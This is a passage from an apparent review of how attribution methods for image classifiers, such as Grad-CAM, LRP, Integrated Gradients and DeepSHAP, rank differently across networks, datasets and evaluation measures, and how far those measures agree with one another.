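CLEVR-XAI uses a Relation Network, which compares pairs of positions. Grad-CAM's averaging step loses information in that network but does no harm in a ResNet. This effect depends on both the method and the network, and it explains at least part of the reversal.

LRP's results also depend on the network. On CLEVR-XAI, merging the batch normalisation layers reversed the order of LRP and Excitation Backprop without changing what the network computed. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, applied LRP to two networks trained on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, several LRP maps had strong noise around the edges of the picture, and LRP had the lowest pointing game score of eight methods. They didn't see this noise on VGG16.

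The ranking of two closely related methods can reverse from one dataset to another. DeepSHAP averages the results of DeepLIFT over several baselines, which makes it slower. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared the two image by image in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images by most measures. The two were much closer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits by almost every measure. The networks also differed between datasets, so the study doesn't show whether the images or the networks caused the change.

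Settings can change a method's rank considerably. Integrated Gradients ranked third on CLEVR-XAI with a grey baseline but would have ranked ninth with a black one. LIME did badly on XAI-TRIS, but on an earlier dataset by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the output of a LIME they had forced to be both robust and faithful closely matched the planted weights. A ranking that mixes tuned and untuned methods therefore partly reflects how much effort the evaluator put into tuning each one.

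But tuning doesn't explain why Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI, since Arras and colleagues tuned the choice of layer for it, along with the settings of most other methods. Tuning also doesn't fully explain why LRP came first, since it ranked first with all six ways of pooling the colour channels in the first version of that study.

### Coarse and fine maps

Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, while gradient-based methods produce scattered points. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on ImageNet photographs with six scores. The table gives the ranks of three methods on ResNet-50 by five of the scores. The sixth score is the share of images for which dimming the image according to the map raises the network's confidence. It gives these three methods the same ranks as Average Drop. AdaSISE is a variant of RISE that covers the image with masks made from the network's own feature maps.

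| Score | Best method | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | RISE | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average Drop | RISE | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Deletion | Integrated Gradients | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ROAD (highest-scored pixels removed) | AdaSISE | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Pointing game | AdaSISE | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Every row uses the same network, photographs and maps. Average Drop penalises maps of scattered points because it multiplies the image by the map, which leaves the picture almost black and sharply lowers the network's confidence. Deletion favours these maps because removing scattered pixels disrupts a network quickly.

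To test this explanation, Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The average drop, where lower is better, fell from 97% to 45% for Integrated Gradients and from 97% to 49% for SmoothGrad. On ROAD, SmoothGrad rose from last place to third. Both methods' deletion scores got worse, slightly for SmoothGrad and from 0.059 to 0.134 for Integrated Gradients. Blurring adds no information about the network, so these changes reflect the texture of the map. Scores on the pointing game hardly changed.

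Gevaert and colleagues found a similar division among fourteen methods on eight datasets. On larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures, and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a variant of Integrated Gradients did well on others. KernelSHAP works with superpixels, so its maps are coarse, like Grad-CAM's.

One of their measures, impact coverage, comes close to a planted region in a real photograph. The evaluator adds a small patch designed to change the network's answer, then takes as many of the highest-scored pixels as the patch contains and computes their IoU with the patch. If $r$ is the rank accuracy, the result is

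$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{r}{2-r}$$

and so it ranks maps of one image exactly as rank accuracy does. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly led on this test. A patch is compact and there is only one of it, which suits a coarse map. The network was also a ResNet, where Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm.

The coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps doesn't explain every result. On CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM put more attribution on the other objects than on the target. Blurring a correct map would spread attribution from the target to its surroundings, but it usually wouldn't give other objects more than the target. In another comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, DeepSHAP clearly beat Grad-CAM on a test that removes whole segments of the image. That test should remove most of a fine map's advantage, so DeepSHAP's maps probably also ranked the regions better.

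### How far the measures agree

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) ask in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* which measures of explanation quality are reliable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues credit them with naming the challenge of unverifiability: without a known correct explanation, nobody can check directly whether a measure scores the right maps highly. Researchers have instead examined whether measures agree with each other and whether each gives stable results.

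Gevaert and colleagues computed rank correlations between more than a dozen measures, most of which alter the image and record the network's response. Correlations between different measures were mostly low. Versions of the same measure that differed only in what replaced the removed pixels agreed much better, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92. The choice of measure therefore matters more than the choice of replacement.

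Vandersmissen and Oramas report that insertion and deletion are negatively correlated, at −0.64 to −0.72 depending on the method, and conclude that the two reward opposite properties. But these correlations compare different photographs explained by the same method. When the network recognises a photograph with high confidence, its output tends to be high throughout both tests, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. A negative correlation could therefore appear even if the quality of the maps never varied.

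The average results of the eight methods avoid this problem because every method explained the same photographs. The correlation between the methods' rankings by insertion and by deletion is −0.62. The conclusion therefore holds for that comparison, although eight methods are a small sample.

Even a measure that disagrees with others may give a stable ranking of its own. Fresz and colleagues tested this for their mosaics with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between human raters. Each mosaic plays the part of a rater that ranks the attribution methods. If $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, then

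$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every mosaic, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. For precision on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. On VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. The rankings were least stable on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, which the networks could hardly distinguish.

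A larger set of mosaics from the same source would probably give a similar ranking in these tests, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, a score that counted the bright pixels in a map could rank the methods identically on every image without measuring faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues also found that different scores usually gave different rankings, however stable each score was. They recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, but no method's average specificity reached 0.6 on ResNet-50.

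The methods also differed in which images they scored poorly on. Except on the most difficult mosaics, the correlation between two methods' scores across images was usually below 0.8. A method with a lower average score therefore still produced the better map for many images.

### From synthetic to real images

Vandersmissen and Oramas chose ImageNet because synthetic datasets offer few guarantees about more realistic settings. Their results give reason for caution, since LRP led on CLEVR-XAI and came last in their pointing game on ResNet-50. But their test had no planted regions, and it used a different network, different images and a different score, so the drop doesn't show that synthetic rankings fail on photographs.

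Karagoz and colleagues ran the same procedure on synthetic shapes and medical scans. Some patterns recurred, including the compact maps of Grad-CAM and its relatives, but the results were less stable on the more complex data. For each method, they compared the order of the masks with and without a threshold, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.67 on flat shapes, 0.42 on both three-dimensional shapes and brain scans, and −0.17 on chest CT scans. Since it was no lower on the brain scans than on the three-dimensional shapes, the difference between real and synthetic images doesn't fully explain the decline. The comparison measures agreement with masks, and the study didn't test whether the networks used the marked regions in the medical scans.

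The two intervention tests by Hesse and colleagues, on computer-drawn birds and on ImageNet photographs, offer a closer comparison because both use the same definition of importance. In both, networks designed to be explainable did best, Integrated Gradients did well among the general methods, and taking absolute values lowered scores. This is some evidence that findings can carry over between tests when the definition stays the same. But both tests come from one research team, and both used networks whose training included images with missing parts, unlike the networks people usually want to explain.
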